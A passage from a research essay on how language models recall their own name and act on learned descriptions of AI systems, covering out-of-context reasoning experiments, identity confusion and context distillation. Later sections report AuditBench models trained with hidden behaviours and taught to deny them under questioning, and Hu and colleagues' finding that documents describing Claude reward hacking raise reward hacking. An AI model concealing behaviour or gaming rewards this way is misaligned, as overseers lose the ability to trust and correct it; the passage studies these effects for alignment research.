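where *L*(language) is the usual loss for predicting text and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. In one version, the vector had to predict the word "Hay". In the other, it had to resemble the vector with which "Hay" enters the network, which ought to make it more suitable as the start of another lookup.

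Neither version raised accuracy on new two-hop questions. The penalty fell to zero on the training questions but stayed near chance level on the test questions, so the model had learned which vectors to produce for particular people rather than a general way to find someone's spouse. The experiment therefore did not test whether a model could use a bridge entity in the right form. Another weakness, which Balesni and colleagues acknowledge, is that the penalty encouraged the model to find Hay but not to use Hay to find anything else.

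### What the upper layers learn

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* gives more direct evidence of a mismatch, from the small model that couldn't use unpractised facts as the second step. At layer 5, where the model had already identified the bridge entity, the researchers replaced the entity's vector with the same entity's vector from a different fact. Early in training, the model usually answered wrongly after this swap. Later it could use either vector, and its accuracy on new two-hop questions improved at about the same time.

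So the first lookup worked, and the problem had to be in the second. Training on single facts doesn't teach the upper layers to look facts up, because the lower layers have already found the answer and the upper layers only need to convert it into the right output token. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive the bridge entity and have to look up a fact about it. They learn to do this only for facts that appear as second steps in training.

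To check this, the researchers tried to predict the model's final vector from its vector at layer 5 using a linear map, roughly a fixed set of weighted sums. The map worked almost perfectly for single facts, as it should if the upper layers were only converting the answer. It worked considerably less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers had to combine the bridge entity with another relation.

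The paper reports two remedies. The first trains only the upper layers further, presenting single facts as internal vectors instead of tokens. This substantially improved accuracy on questions the model had previously failed. The second is a looped model, which sends its results through the same four layers again, so those layers have to handle both ordinary input and their own output. When only the second fact had never appeared in a two-hop question, looping raised accuracy from near chance to 97%. A similar model trained on natural-language facts from Wikidata reached 79%.

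The loop also made an entity's vector as the result of a lookup more similar to its vector as the starting point of one. The researchers compared the entity's vector after the first lookup with its vector near the start of the network when its name appeared in the text. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one.

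### Mapping an entity to itself

In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) tried to remove the mismatch by changing the training data. "Identity" here refers to the mathematical identity function, which returns its input unchanged, not to a model's sense of which AI it is.

Researchers trained small transformers from scratch on pairs of artificial facts, *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*, and tested them on going from *a* to *c*. Without further training, the models failed. When the researchers took the internal state a model had produced while answering *b* and inserted it where *b* would normally appear as input, the model couldn't find *c*. They then added training examples of the form *b* → *b*, in which the model repeats the bridge entity. In the easiest setting, with one kind of first step, models of several designs then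 answered nearly all the new two-hop questions correctly. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of kinds rose from one to nine.

A simplified model with one layer helps to explain why repetition works. It has a table *W* in which each input token gives a score to each possible output. For a two-hop question with relations *r*₁ and *r*₂, the score of an answer *c* is

*W*(*a*, *c*) + *W*(*r*₁, *c*) + *W*(*r*₂, *c*)

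The relations mainly select the right kind of answer, so getting the correct *c* depends on whether the row for *a* favours it. No training example requires this, but the examples *a* → *b* and *b* → *b* make both rows favour *b*, and the row for *b* must also favour *c* to get the second fact right. Training by gradient descent tends towards tables with a small nuclear norm, a measure that is lower when many rows share a few patterns. The row for *a* therefore comes to favour *c* as well.

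Under certain assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that in the easiest setting the correct *c* always gets the highest score with the repetition examples and never does without them. But a single layer can't make two lookups in sequence, so their one-layer model has learned a direct link from *a* to *c*, which they acknowledge is a shortcut. As the task became harder, ordinary GPT-2-style models lost accuracy along with the one-layer model, which suggests that they relied on much the same shortcut. Stronger regularisation (pressure during training towards simpler solutions) improved accuracy on the harder tasks. It also brought the state that led to *b* closer to the state for *b*, which looks more like a real two-step process.

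Large pretrained models can already repeat a name when asked, so they may need this training less. In the earlier version of Lin, Chen and Xu's *Identity Bridge*, adding the repetition examples when finetuning pretrained models did not significantly improve accuracy. Biran and colleagues' back-patching results also suggest that pretrained models can sometimes use an internal result to start another lookup when the facts are familiar. The mismatch is probably worse for facts learned only in finetuning, where Balesni and colleagues saw complete failure.

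### Tracing Pangolin through the layers

These findings are about people, cities and artificial symbols, so applying them to a model's own name is an inference. Suppose the model in the Pangolin example has to begin its reply about the weather without reasoning in writing.

If the system prompt is "You are Pangolin", the name's tokens enter at the first layer. By Geva and colleagues' account, the early MLPs add what the model has learned about Pangolin to the vector at the name's last token, including that it answers in German and that Latent AI makes it. The weather question can't affect this step because it comes after the name, and tokens can't attend to later ones. At the final position, where the assistant's turn opens, attention in the upper layers can then copy "German" from Pangolin's vector and make "Es" a likely first word, all with only one lookup.

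Even this lookup could fail, because the user hasn't asked which language Pangolin speaks, whereas "Beats Music is owned by" calls for a particular fact. *Summing Up the Facts* describes attention heads that can retrieve attributes of a name that the prompt doesn't call for, and these heads might make German available anyway. Otherwise, the model would need to have learned to look up the assistant's habits when it starts a reply.

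When the name is trained into the weights and the system prompt is empty, the model has to produce "Pangolin" internally, probably at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. If it learned its name from conversations in which users asked for it, a question about the weather may not trigger the name. If the name does appear, it may appear only in the middle layers, when the early MLPs that would have linked a written "Pangolin" to German have already run. It may also be in a form that lets the model write "Pangolin" but not look up what Pangolin does.

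The two lookups need to succeed by the time the model chooses its first word, because it can't easily recover later in the reply. Once it has written "It's sunny", the context contains an English sentence to continue and still doesn't include the model's name.

Training might make this easier. The marker's tokens enter at the first layer, just as a name's do, so with enough training the early MLPs might add "Pangolin" at the marker within a few layers, leaving the later layers for the second lookup. Training could also link the marker directly to German, as it may when a description is attached to the assistant without a name.

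Biran and colleagues' methods could help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could decode the vector at the marker to see whether "Pangolin" appears and at which layer. If it appears only late, inserting that vector into an earlier layer might make the model answer in German. If that fails but inserting the vector of a written "Pangolin" works, the form of the name is the more likely problem. If the model answers in German without "Pangolin" ever appearing at the marker, it has probably learned a direct link.

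## When the prompt supplies the name

A model that reads the name Pangolin in its prompt needs to recall only one fact, that Pangolin answers in German. Berglund and colleagues tested whether models recall such facts and act on them. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own task, and finetuned models on descriptions of the chatbots but no examples of the tasks. They asked 100 questions for each chatbot and averaged the accuracy over the seven tasks. A model could fail because it didn't apply the description, or because it couldn't do the task, for instance if it didn't know the calling code for Zimbabwe.

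Berglund and colleagues used four sizes of GPT-3, the largest with 175 billion parameters (GPT-3-175B), and two of LLaMA-1. All were base models, which have learned to continue text but not to act as assistants. The researchers doubted that such models know they are language models, so a trained identity probably didn't compete with the names in the prompts.

### Copies, paraphrases and demonstrations

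In the first version of the experiment, the researchers wrote one sentence about each chatbot and trained GPT-3-175B on 300 copies of each sentence. The model's accuracy was at most 6%, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the grading of one task. The model scored higher after one pass through the data than after five.

They then replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases per chatbot. ChatGPT wrote these from a few handwritten sentences, turning "The Pangolin AI replies in German" into "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", for example. The researchers checked by hand that no paraphrase contained an example of the task. With paraphrases alone, GPT-3-175B got 17% right.

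Accuracy rose to 37% when they also added demonstrations from three other chatbots that were not in the test. The training set described each one and included 50 examples of it replying as described, so a model could learn that descriptions predict replies. With demonstrations but no paraphrases, accuracy was no better than before training, but replacing even a tenth of the copies with paraphrases improved it significantly.

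Berglund and colleagues leave open why paraphrases matter so much. A model can predict 300 copies of a sentence by memorising its exact wording, which may be of little use when "Pangolin" appears in a different sentence. Pretraining data usually contains many phrasings of a fact without anyone having to add them.

The training set had only 3,150 documents, nearly all about the chatbots. To see whether that mattered, the researchers mixed in ordinary web text. Accuracy fell only modestly, even when web text made up 80% of the data. The researchers also repeated the experiment with different tasks, and larger models again did better than smaller ones.

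### What the average of 37% contains

The average hides large differences between tasks. These are the scores with paraphrases, demonstrations and the chatbot's name in the prompt.

| Chatbot and task | GPT-3-175B | Smallest GPT-3 | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka: say "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% | 60% | 98% |
| Raccoon: give the antonym of an adjective | 70% | 0% | 31% |
| Aardvark: give a country's calling code | 60% | 0% | 0% |
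| Narwhal: give the sentiment of a text | 10% | 10% | 35% |
| Kakapo: extract the name from a text | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Pangolin: answer in German | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross: answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Quokka's task is much the easiest, because the descriptions contain the very sentence that the model has to produce. Without Quokka, GPT-3-175B's average is

(0.7 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 0.25

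or 25%. The same calculation gives the smallest GPT-3 less than 2%, so nearly all of its success came from repeating a phrase. The larger model's advantage is therefore more impressive than the overall averages of 37% and 10% suggest.

GPT-3-175B never answered in German as Pangolin with this prompt. The rest of the prompt may have made the described behavior less likely. An English question makes an English answer likely, and a factual question makes a correct answer likely, so a model playing Pangolin or Albatross has to depart from the obvious continuation. A lone adjective or country name leaves more possible continuations open. GPT-3-175B probably didn't lack the necessary knowledge, since it could already answer in German and even the smallest models could recall the descriptions.

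Some replies may also have recited a description without following it. One sample reply in the instructions for grading Albatross's answers is an explanation that Albatross is programmed to answer incorrectly. The grader was to mark this reply as irrelevant, although it shows that a model can retrieve the right description without acting on it.

Berglund and colleagues also tried putting the task in the prompt, along with a few examples of following other instructions. Every model did better this way than when it had to recall the task from training, and the gap was wider for the largest GPT-3 model than for the second largest. The largest model was better at carrying out tasks, but this improvement did not fully extend to tasks it had to remember.

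A score of 0% doesn't prove that a description had no effect. In another experiment, the researchers took LLaMA-7B, which had answered 9% of Pangolin's questions in German, and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. For a reply *y*, the reward was

*R*(*y*) = sentiment(*y*) + 10 × is_german(*y*)

where the first term runs from 0 to 1 according to how positive the reply is, and the second is 1 for a German reply and 0 for any other. The prompts were in English and asked how Pangolin would respond to a request for a film review. A model that had trained on Pangolin's descriptions was replying in German 88% of the time after 500 steps. A control model, whose training set left out only those descriptions, never discovered that German paid better. It learned to write more positive reviews instead.

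The descriptions had evidently made German likely enough under Pangolin's name for the reward to reinforce it. The habit was also mostly limited to that name. When the researchers put Barracuda in the prompt instead, the increase in German was about a tenth as large, and with Narwhal it was even smaller.

### How the prompts refer to Pangolin

For questions of identity, the wording of the prompts matters as much as the scores. Berglund and colleagues used five main prompt formats, and only one addresses the model as Pangolin.

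| Format | How Pangolin appears | GPT-3-175B | Second-largest GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong CoT | "You are Pangolin, responding to a user in training" | 42% | 20% |
| Simple v2 (the default) | "Pangolin is given the input", then the question and "Pangolin:" | 37% | 29% |
| Weak CoT | "How would Pangolin respond to this?" | 34% | 19% |
| Simple v1 | The question, then "Pangolin:" | 29% | 16% |
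| Python | The name of a function in a line of code | 19% | 7% |

The 37% result comes from the default, third-person format. It shows that a name in the context can make a model recall a description stored in its weights, but it does not test what happens when a model reads that it is Pangolin. The 17% result from paraphrases alone shows the same thing more clearly, because that model's finetuning data contained no demonstrations and so no conversation beginning "You are".

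Third-person prompts can also produce third-person answers. After the reinforcement learning experiment, a prompt in the Weak CoT format asked how Narwhal would respond to a request for a review of the film *Cutthroat Island*. The model wrote "Narwhal greatly enjoyed Cutthroat Island", describing Narwhal instead of speaking as Narwhal. This is a reasonable way to continue the prompt.

The Strong CoT (chain of thought) format did best with GPT-3-175B, but there are at least two other explanations for its lead over the default. The model had seen this format in all the demonstrations during training. The other formats were new to it, because the researchers wanted to test whether the descriptions would carry over to unfamiliar prompts. Strong CoT also lets the model write out a thought before it replies. In the paper's example, Pangolin first writes that as a German-speaking model it must respond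 in German, so when it answers, the instruction is already in its context and it no longer has to retrieve it.

The lead is small and inconsistent. A 5-point lead averaged over seven tasks could come from a 35-point improvement on a single task. The second-largest GPT-3 did 9 points worse with "You are" than with the default. Across all the models, Berglund and colleagues found no significant advantage for the two formats that can prompt written reasoning. To isolate the effect of "You are Pangolin", they would have needed to use it in a format that was new to the model and left no room for reasoning.

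Other details of format had much larger effects. When the researchers added an example of a different chatbot acting on its description, as a hint that the model should do the same, GPT-3-175B's accuracy fell from 34% to 8% with the Weak CoT format and from 19% to 5% with the Python format. A difference of a few points between "You are Pangolin" and "Pangolin is given the input" is therefore weak evidence about the effect of identity.

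### A developer or a feature instead of a name

In the last version of the experiment, Berglund and colleagues removed the name from the prompt. They gave each chatbot two aliases, one based on its developer and one on a feature. Pangolin became "Latent's AI assistant" and "the AI assistant with a 64k context window" (the context window is the amount of text a model can read at once). They added 200 documents per chatbot that connected its name with an alias. Documents that contained an alias never mentioned the task, so a model had to connect the alias to Pangolin, and then Pangolin to German.

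The training data gave the models some help with this. The added demonstrations, again for the three extra chatbots, spelled out every step of the inference. In one, a chatbot notes that Reshape's memory-efficient assistant is Barracuda, concludes that it must be Barracuda, recalls that Barracuda speaks French, and answers in French. The order of the facts also helped. Models often can't reverse a fact they learned in one direction, but both linking documents printed in the paper mention the context window before the name, as the test requires.

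Even so, the best score was 9%, from LLaMA-13B. The same model averages 23% over the tasks in the table above, where the prompt gave it the name in the same default format. If the second lookup worked as often as it had before, the model got from the alias to the name in about

0.09 / 0.23 ≈ 0.39

or 39% of cases. This is a rough estimate, because the training sets differed and a score of 9% isn't far above the 2% that GPT-3-175B got without any finetuning. A model could also reach 9% by answering 63% of one chatbot's questions correctly and none of the others.

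The alias scores depended even more on the format than the scores with a name did. Most were close to zero, but in the Simple v1 format, GPT-3 models answered most of the questions meant for Pangolin in German. GPT-3-175B had never answered in German when the default prompt gave it the name. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this, since neither "Pangolin" nor "German" appears in the prompt.

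Their explanation is plausible, but the scores alone don't rule out a simpler one. If this format made the models reply in German no matter which alias it contained, they would do well on Pangolin's task and fail nearly all the others, which is roughly what happened. The training documents would still have influenced the replies, but the models wouldn't have worked out which chatbot the alias meant. Counting German replies to the other chatbots' aliases would show which explanation is right.

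Because the alias scores are so low, researchers testing whether a model will act on documents about a product should put the product's name in the prompt. If they use only the company's name, a failure may just mean that the model didn't connect the company with the product.

### PRISM-4

Researchers now combine learned descriptions with a prompted name on a much larger scale. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models with hidden behaviours to test methods of uncovering those behaviours. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, promoting itself, or becoming increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. Half of the models first learned their behaviour from documents about a fictitious AI, PRISM-4, made by a company called Nexus Research, and the other half from conversations that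 demonstrated the behaviour.

For each behaviour, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a story in which researchers discover the behaviour in PRISM-4, along with about ten key facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku then turned this material into 40,000 documents using Slocum and colleagues' synthetic document method. The researchers trained Llama on the documents once, then tested it with a system prompt that began "You are PRISM-4" and described PRISM-4 as a state-of-the-art model from Nexus Research, but did not mention the behaviour.

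This setup is closer to a real assistant than the default prompt in the 2023 experiments was. The model has been trained as an assistant, and the prompt addresses it directly and uses the same name as the documents. To act on what it has learned, the model has to recall how PRISM-4 behaves and recognise a situation that calls for that behaviour. Some of the behaviours appear in almost every conversation, while others depend on the topic. One model, for instance, expresses scepticism about AI regulation only when someone brings up specific legislation.

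Sheshadri and colleagues measured the strength of each behaviour by holding conversations in 50 scenarios designed to bring it out. A language model scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the measure was the proportion that scored at least 5. All 56 models, including the 28 that began with documents, showed their behaviour more often than ordinary Llama. The paper plots the proportions without listing them, but the researchers' summary describes them as well above Llama's. Versions built on a smaller Qwen model also showed the behaviours.

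Before the measurements, the researchers gave every model adversarial training, which taught it not to confess its behaviour under questioning. This training included 1,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, to keep the model from losing it. By then, even the models first trained on documents had seen examples of what PRISM-4 does, so these results don't come from documents and a name alone.

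The adversarial training probably also strengthened the model's identity. Another language model had rewritten the training replies to remove any confession. It was also instructed to delete claims to be a different model and suggestions that PRISM-4 was fictional or a role. A model trained on such replies learns to keep identifying as PRISM-4 when a user challenges it. Its identity in the test therefore comes partly from training, even though the prompt also supplies the name.

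There is less information about the models before adversarial training, but it better shows what documents can do. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the documents were enough to produce the behaviour in a model prompted to act as PRISM-4. They also report that, at this stage, models trained on documents admitted to their hidden behaviour on about 51% of the prompts designed to draw out a confession, compared with about 9% for models trained on conversations. These rates suggest that the models trained on documents took the documents to be about themselves.

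These confessions are surprising because the researchers had asked for stories in which PRISM-4 denies its behaviour, so a model that fully followed the documents' descriptions would have denied it too. The models may have learned the behaviour better than the denial, which may have been less prominent in the documents. For some prompts, the researchers also made denial difficult by supplying the first words of an admission and letting the model continue.

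Sheshadri and colleagues don't report how strong the behaviours are without the PRISM-4 prompt. Llama may flatter users or promote itself only when the prompt names it as PRISM-4, or training on 40,000 documents may have changed how it behaves under any name. Comparing the trained models with ordinary Llama can't tell us which is true, because the trained models had both the documents and the name.

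The main tool that did not use this prompt was one for completing raw text, which leaves out the system prompt and all other conversation formatting. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator a version of this tool that wrote many varied openings for the model to continue. With it, the investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 87% or 83% of its attempts on the models trained on documents, depending on the type of adversarial training. But these figures measure how often the investigator guessed the behaviour correctly, and a model may reveal the behaviour by writing another document about PRISM-4 without behaving like PRISM-4 itself.

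## How a name is trained into a model and how reliably it is recalled

Reading about Pangolin does not teach a model to call itself Pangolin, so a developer who wants it to use that name has to train it to do so. nanochat's *custom identity* guide, for people who train their own small chatbot, explains that nanochat learns from general internet text and has no knowledge of itself by default. The user writes a file of facts about the bot, has a language model turn them into conversations, and mixes these into supervised finetuning, the stage in which a model learns from example conversations. The user then asks the bot about itself to check that it learned the identity.

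### Conversations about who the model is

In July 2026 the Marin Community, which develops open models, finished generating a much larger set of the same kind of data, with 896,422 synthetic conversations and about 100 million tokens. The set is meant to be a small part of a pretraining mixture, so a model would be trained on its own name earlier than nanochat is.

In a typical conversation, someone asks who trained the model, and it replies "I was trained by the Marin Community." In another, the user tells the model that it is Gemini, from Google, and it replies that it is Marin's Latest MoE (mixture of experts, a type of network) and that Google did not train it. Each record contains the conversation as plain text and as a list of messages, plus an identifier, a token count and the name of the identity profile. Other fields give the aspect of identity, the topic, and whether the profile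 contains the requested fact. If the profile lacks the fact, as with the release date, the model replies that the information is not known and that it should not guess.

Marin's training data includes text derived from DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, and a model trained on it could pick up one of those names. Some of the conversations address this risk by having users ask about these sources. The model acknowledges them and says that they do not determine its identity.

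A language model wrote the questions in many styles, but the answers come from a short list of fixed sentences. The varied questions should help the model give its name however a user asks for it. But the conversations are all about the model's identity, so they don't train it to use its name when deciding how to answer a question about something else, such as the weather. The name "Marin's Latest MoE" could also cause difficulties if news articles use a different one, because the model would then have to recall that both names refer to it. The dataset comes with no measurement of how often a model trained on it names itself correctly.

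### Distilling a prompt into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to answer without a prompt as it would if the prompt were present. Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues (2026) used this method in *EDGE-OPD* to give a new name to Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small open model. Their prompt was a paragraph beginning "You are EdgeRunner AI". It included the name of the team that designed the assistant, the assistant's purpose of providing military-specific intelligence, and an instruction to always identify itself as EdgeRunner AI when asked.

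The same model acts as both student and teacher. The student answers a question without the paragraph in its context. The teacher, which has the paragraph in its context, assigns a probability to each token of the student's answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In its basic form, this method never got the student to call itself EdgeRunner AI, because the teacher could only score tokens the student had written, and the student had almost no chance of writing "EdgeRunner".

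The researchers solved this by showing the student the paragraph while it wrote half of its answers, then removing the paragraph when they updated the weights. All seven versions that used this change learned the name. To find out which tokens mattered, Lazaridis and colleagues measured how much the paragraph changed the teacher's probability for each one:

*e*(*t*) = log *p*(*y*(*t*) | question, paragraph, answer so far) − log *p*(*y*(*t*) | question, answer so far)

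Here *y*(*t*) is the token at position *t*. The value is positive if the paragraph makes the token more likely, as it should for "EdgeRunner". A model trained only on tokens with positive values gave the new name in 50% of its answers to questions such as "Who are you?" Training only on tokens with negative values, or only on those with values near zero, left the rate at 0%.

Even the successful versions were unreliable. Their best rates ranged from 52% to 67%, and typical performance was probably lower, because each figure is the highest among several saved copies of the model. The model that scored 50% gave its old name or a generic one, such as "AI assistant", about 10% of the time. The automatic scoring recognised no name in the remaining 40% or so of its answers. The researchers used one small model and ran several experiments only once, so a large developer could probably do much better.

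### How often models give the wrong name

In 2026 a researcher tested how reliably 102 publicly available models gave their own names. Each model received 32 prompts in English and Chinese, from "What is your name?" to simple greetings, over 56 calls with no system prompt. The researcher excluded another 25 models because every available provider added a hidden system prompt, which could have supplied a name.

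Of the 102 models, 64 never identified as a different model. The other 38 did so at least once, in their answers or their written reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, at 77%, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 39%, Step 3.5 Flash at 27%, Mercury 2 at 23% and DeepSeek V3 at 16%.

In a later sweep, 190 models each answered eight short questions five times in each of eight languages, which gives 320 answers per model. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. Across all models, about 8% of answers contained a wrong name, so a minority of models must account for most of the errors.

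The rise from 37% of models in the first sweep to 60% in the second doesn't show that models are getting worse. A model that gives a wrong name with probability *p* on each call will do so at least once in *n* calls with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

if the errors are independent. With an error rate of 1%, this comes to 43% for 56 calls and 96% for 320. Errors aren't really independent, because they cluster in particular languages, but asking more questions will still catch more models. The rate per answer is therefore a better guide to how reliable a trained name is.

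In the second sweep, models made the fewest mistakes in English and the most in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, so a test in English would have missed the problem. Models in the Qwen2.5 family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often gave wrong names in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. Whether a model recalls a trained name can therefore depend on the language of the conversation, while a name in the system prompt is in the context whatever language the user writes in. The hosting service also seemed to matter, since Opus 4.8 made more mistakes through Google's Vertex service than through Anthropic's own. The reason for this difference is unclear.

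Indirect questions produce much higher error rates. *STEMMA* hid questions about identity in stories, pictures and unrelated tasks, and followed up as many as three times if a model avoided answering. It tested 16 models in up to 120 conversations each. Depending on the model, the share of conversations with a direct claim to a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%. It was 61% for Kimi K2.5 and 66% for Step 3.5 Flash, well above their rates on plain questions. These figures measure how well a model keeps its identity under pressure. Some of the prompts came with their own system prompts, so the results don't show what a model would do with an empty one.

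### Why models take another model's name

Models probably give the wrong name partly because their training data contains text by or about other assistants. Soon after ChatGPT's release, nearly any model trained to be an assistant would say that OpenAI had made it. ChatGPT was by far the most common example of an AI assistant in these models' training data, and they had little training on their own names. Claude models sometimes call themselves Qwen or DeepSeek in Chinese, which fits this explanation because Chinese text by an AI is especially likely to come from one of those models. But this evidence is circumstantial. A proper test would train the same model with and without other assistants' text and compare the names it gives.

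Developers may also train a model directly on another model's answers, which is called distillation. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name in the larger sweep, it was Claude about 95% to 100% of the time, so they seem to have learned that particular name. Anthropic has publicly accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, along with DeepSeek and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs, using about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Another model, Perceptron Mk1, gave wrong names in 88% of its answers but spread them over more than a dozen identities, so it seems to have no settled name.

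Consistent errors support the distillation explanation without proving it, because ordinary web text could also make one name dominant. *STEMMA* also suggests distillation as a cause, but it tests each model separately and doesn't trace where a name came from.

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, considered whether a confused model is another developer's product under a new label. They found identity confusion in 7 of 27 models. They compared the models' outputs, which were usually similar for versions of the same model and distinct for different models. The confused models' outputs were distinct, so Li and colleagues concluded that the false names were hallucinations and not signs of reuse. This is good evidence against relabelling, but it doesn't rule out distillation, since a model can learn from ChatGPT's answers and still write differently from ChatGPT.

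Too little training on the model's own name probably contributes as well. In *STEMMA*, the rate of false claims fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. The paper suggests that the newer versions had stronger identity training, but says this needs further investigation. If so, developers can correct most of these errors from one version to the next, perhaps without removing other assistants' text from the training data.

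### Developer, family and exact version

A model can know its developer and family without knowing its version. Both sweeps compared the name a model gave with its official family name. If Claude Opus 4.8 had called itself Claude 3, the answer would have counted as correct, so the sweeps' error rates don't include mistakes about versions.

Li and colleagues collected reports of GPT-4 identifying itself as GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 when users asked through the API. Pretraining may be part of the cause, because most of the text a model is trained on dates from before its release and so contains far more about earlier versions than about the new one. The developer's name usually stays the same across versions, so a model has many more chances to learn it.

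The wording of the question also affects the answer. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both said Claude 2.0 when asked "Which version of Claude are you?" That question assumes that the model is Claude, so the answers may show only that the models accepted the premise. The larger sweep used a less leading question, "Are you X?", with the names of ten real models and three invented ones. Models accepted Qwen most often, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and almost never accepted Mistral or Llama. If models were just agreeing with the user, they should have accepted all the names about equally often.

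Anthropic doesn't rely on training alone for a model to identify its version. *Prompting best practices*, its guide for developers, recommends that if an application needs Claude to identify itself correctly, the prompt should state the assistant's name, its developer and the current model, such as Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic does this in its own apps, where the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 includes that exact version, according to the company's *system prompts* page. These prompts don't apply to the API, so the same model may identify its version correctly in Anthropic's app but not in another company's product.

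A trained identity may therefore be enough for the model to connect a general description of Claude with itself. The model is more likely to recognize a description of how Opus 5.5 behaves in safety tests as being about itself if the prompt states the version. Otherwise, it may apply what it has learned about an older Claude.

### When the name is wrong

A wrong name leads a model to the wrong descriptions. If Kimi K2.5 identifies itself as Claude, it may act on what it has read about Claude rather than about Kimi. Even if the second lookup, from name to descriptions, works perfectly, it could still produce the behaviour of another company's model. DeepSeek V3 came close to this in the smaller sweep, when it reasoned in writing that it should respond as ChatGPT. After it wrote that name, only the second lookup remained between it and whatever it had learned about ChatGPT's behaviour.

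An unstable name can also make behaviour inconsistent. A model that gives its name as Claude in English and DeepSeek in Chinese might follow descriptions of Claude with some users and descriptions of DeepSeek with others. For most models, though, wrong names are probably a minor problem. The median model gets its name wrong in fewer than one answer in a hundred, whereas models often fail to combine two facts even when they have learned both.

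### When the name is right but not in use

Nearly all of these tests consist of questions about the model itself, so a correct answer doesn't show that the name affects the model's answers on other subjects.

The best evidence that this difference matters comes from *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, which gave GPT-4o a list of positive and negative words and asked it to write one of two names, such as GPT or Claude, after each word. On ChatGPT's website, which adds a system prompt, its choices favoured GPT 90% of the time against Claude and 98% against Gemini. Through the API with no system prompt, the figures were 51% and 53%, no better than chance. Adding one line that told GPT-4o it was ChatGPT raised them to 91% and 94%, and a line giving it a rival's name made it favour the rival.

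GPT-4o strongly favoured one of the names in most conversations, but which one it favoured changed, so its scores averaged 51%. The scores for individual conversations had a standard deviation of 0.46, close to the maximum of about 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1. The name it favoured may have depended on something as trivial as the order in which the names appeared.

The researchers also replaced the names with words such as "me" and "not me". GPT-4o then strongly associated itself with the positive words, even without a system prompt. It seems to have learned a positive association with "me" without connecting "me" to GPT. That connection is the first hop that a trained identity has to supply. This evidence is only suggestive, because the positive association may come simply from how people use the word "me".

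According to the paper, GPT-4o behaved this way because the API version lacked information about which model it was. The main evidence is its answer that it was Claude 2.0, but that answer was a response to a leading question. GPT-4o might have given the right name if asked neutrally and still not have used it in the word task. Either way, whatever GPT-4o had learned about its name in training had no measurable effect on the task until the prompt supplied the name.

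*EDGE-OPD* appears at first to offer evidence in the other direction. Lazaridis and colleagues ran a second test that added 12 ordinary requests, such as computing 17 × 23, to the 12 identity questions, to see whether the new name appeared elsewhere. The highest score was 69%. If that covered all 24 prompts, the model must have named itself in at least

(0.69 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.38

or 38% of its answers to ordinary requests, even if it did so every time someone asked who it was. But a figure caption in the paper describes the plotted scores from this test as covering only the identity questions. That reading also fits the numbers better, because the best score of every version on the second test is within about two percentage points of its best score on the first. The results therefore probably don't show whether the name came up in answer to ordinary requests.

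A model can also act on a description attached to its name without mentioning the name. Pangolin, for example, should reply in German when asked about the weather. The EdgeRunner paragraph included such a description, that the assistant's purpose was to provide military-specific intelligence, but the tests checked only for the name.

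## Applying descriptions when the prompt contains no name

Several experiments have changed a model's behaviour by training it on descriptions of AI, even though the test prompts apparently didn't name the model. The models may have recalled their own names and then what they had learned about the AIs with those names. But a model can also act on a description without using a name, and most of the experiments don't show which happened. Which explanation is more plausible depends on whom the documents describe, what information the test prompt gives the model about itself, and whether the model already had the identity described in the documents.

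### Documents about Claude

Hu and colleagues wrote two sets of documents about Claude, one in which it never reward hacks and one in which it does so whenever it can. Both sets use terms related to reward hacking about equally often, so a difference between the resulting models should come from the claims in the documents rather than their topic. The first set had 92 million tokens and the second 150 million, but most of the change in behaviour came within about the first 59 million.

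Hu and colleagues further trained base models of several sizes, including a Haiku model, so these models probably had no trained identity as Claude. The test prompt began with a few transcripts of an assistant behaving well. The model then received a task that tempted it to cheat, such as writing a highly persuasive review of a phone, and reasoned in a scratchpad before answering. The sample tasks in the paper don't mention Claude, and the transcripts label the speakers only "Human" and "Assistant".

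Training on documents in which Claude reward hacks raised the largest model's rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and training on documents in which it never does lowered the rate to 3.5%. In Haiku, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the former and fell to 2.9% with the latter. However, the reward-hacking documents did not raise the rate in one of the other models, and the documents without reward hacking did not lower it in the smallest. Some of the grading criteria were also loose enough for an honest reply to count as a hack. The scratchpads are clearer evidence. After training on the reward-hacking documents, the largest model reasoned about maximising its reward in 7.3% of cases, up from 0.5%.

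A model could apply these documents to its own behaviour by guessing that "Assistant" is Claude. If it wrote this guess in the scratchpad, it would need only one more step of recall. But some of the facts behind the documents aren't about Claude. One is that any language model focused on maximising reward will drift towards reward hacking. To apply that fact, a model only has to take itself to be a language model. In the printed scratchpad excerpts, the model talks in the first person about maximising reward but doesn't mention Claude.

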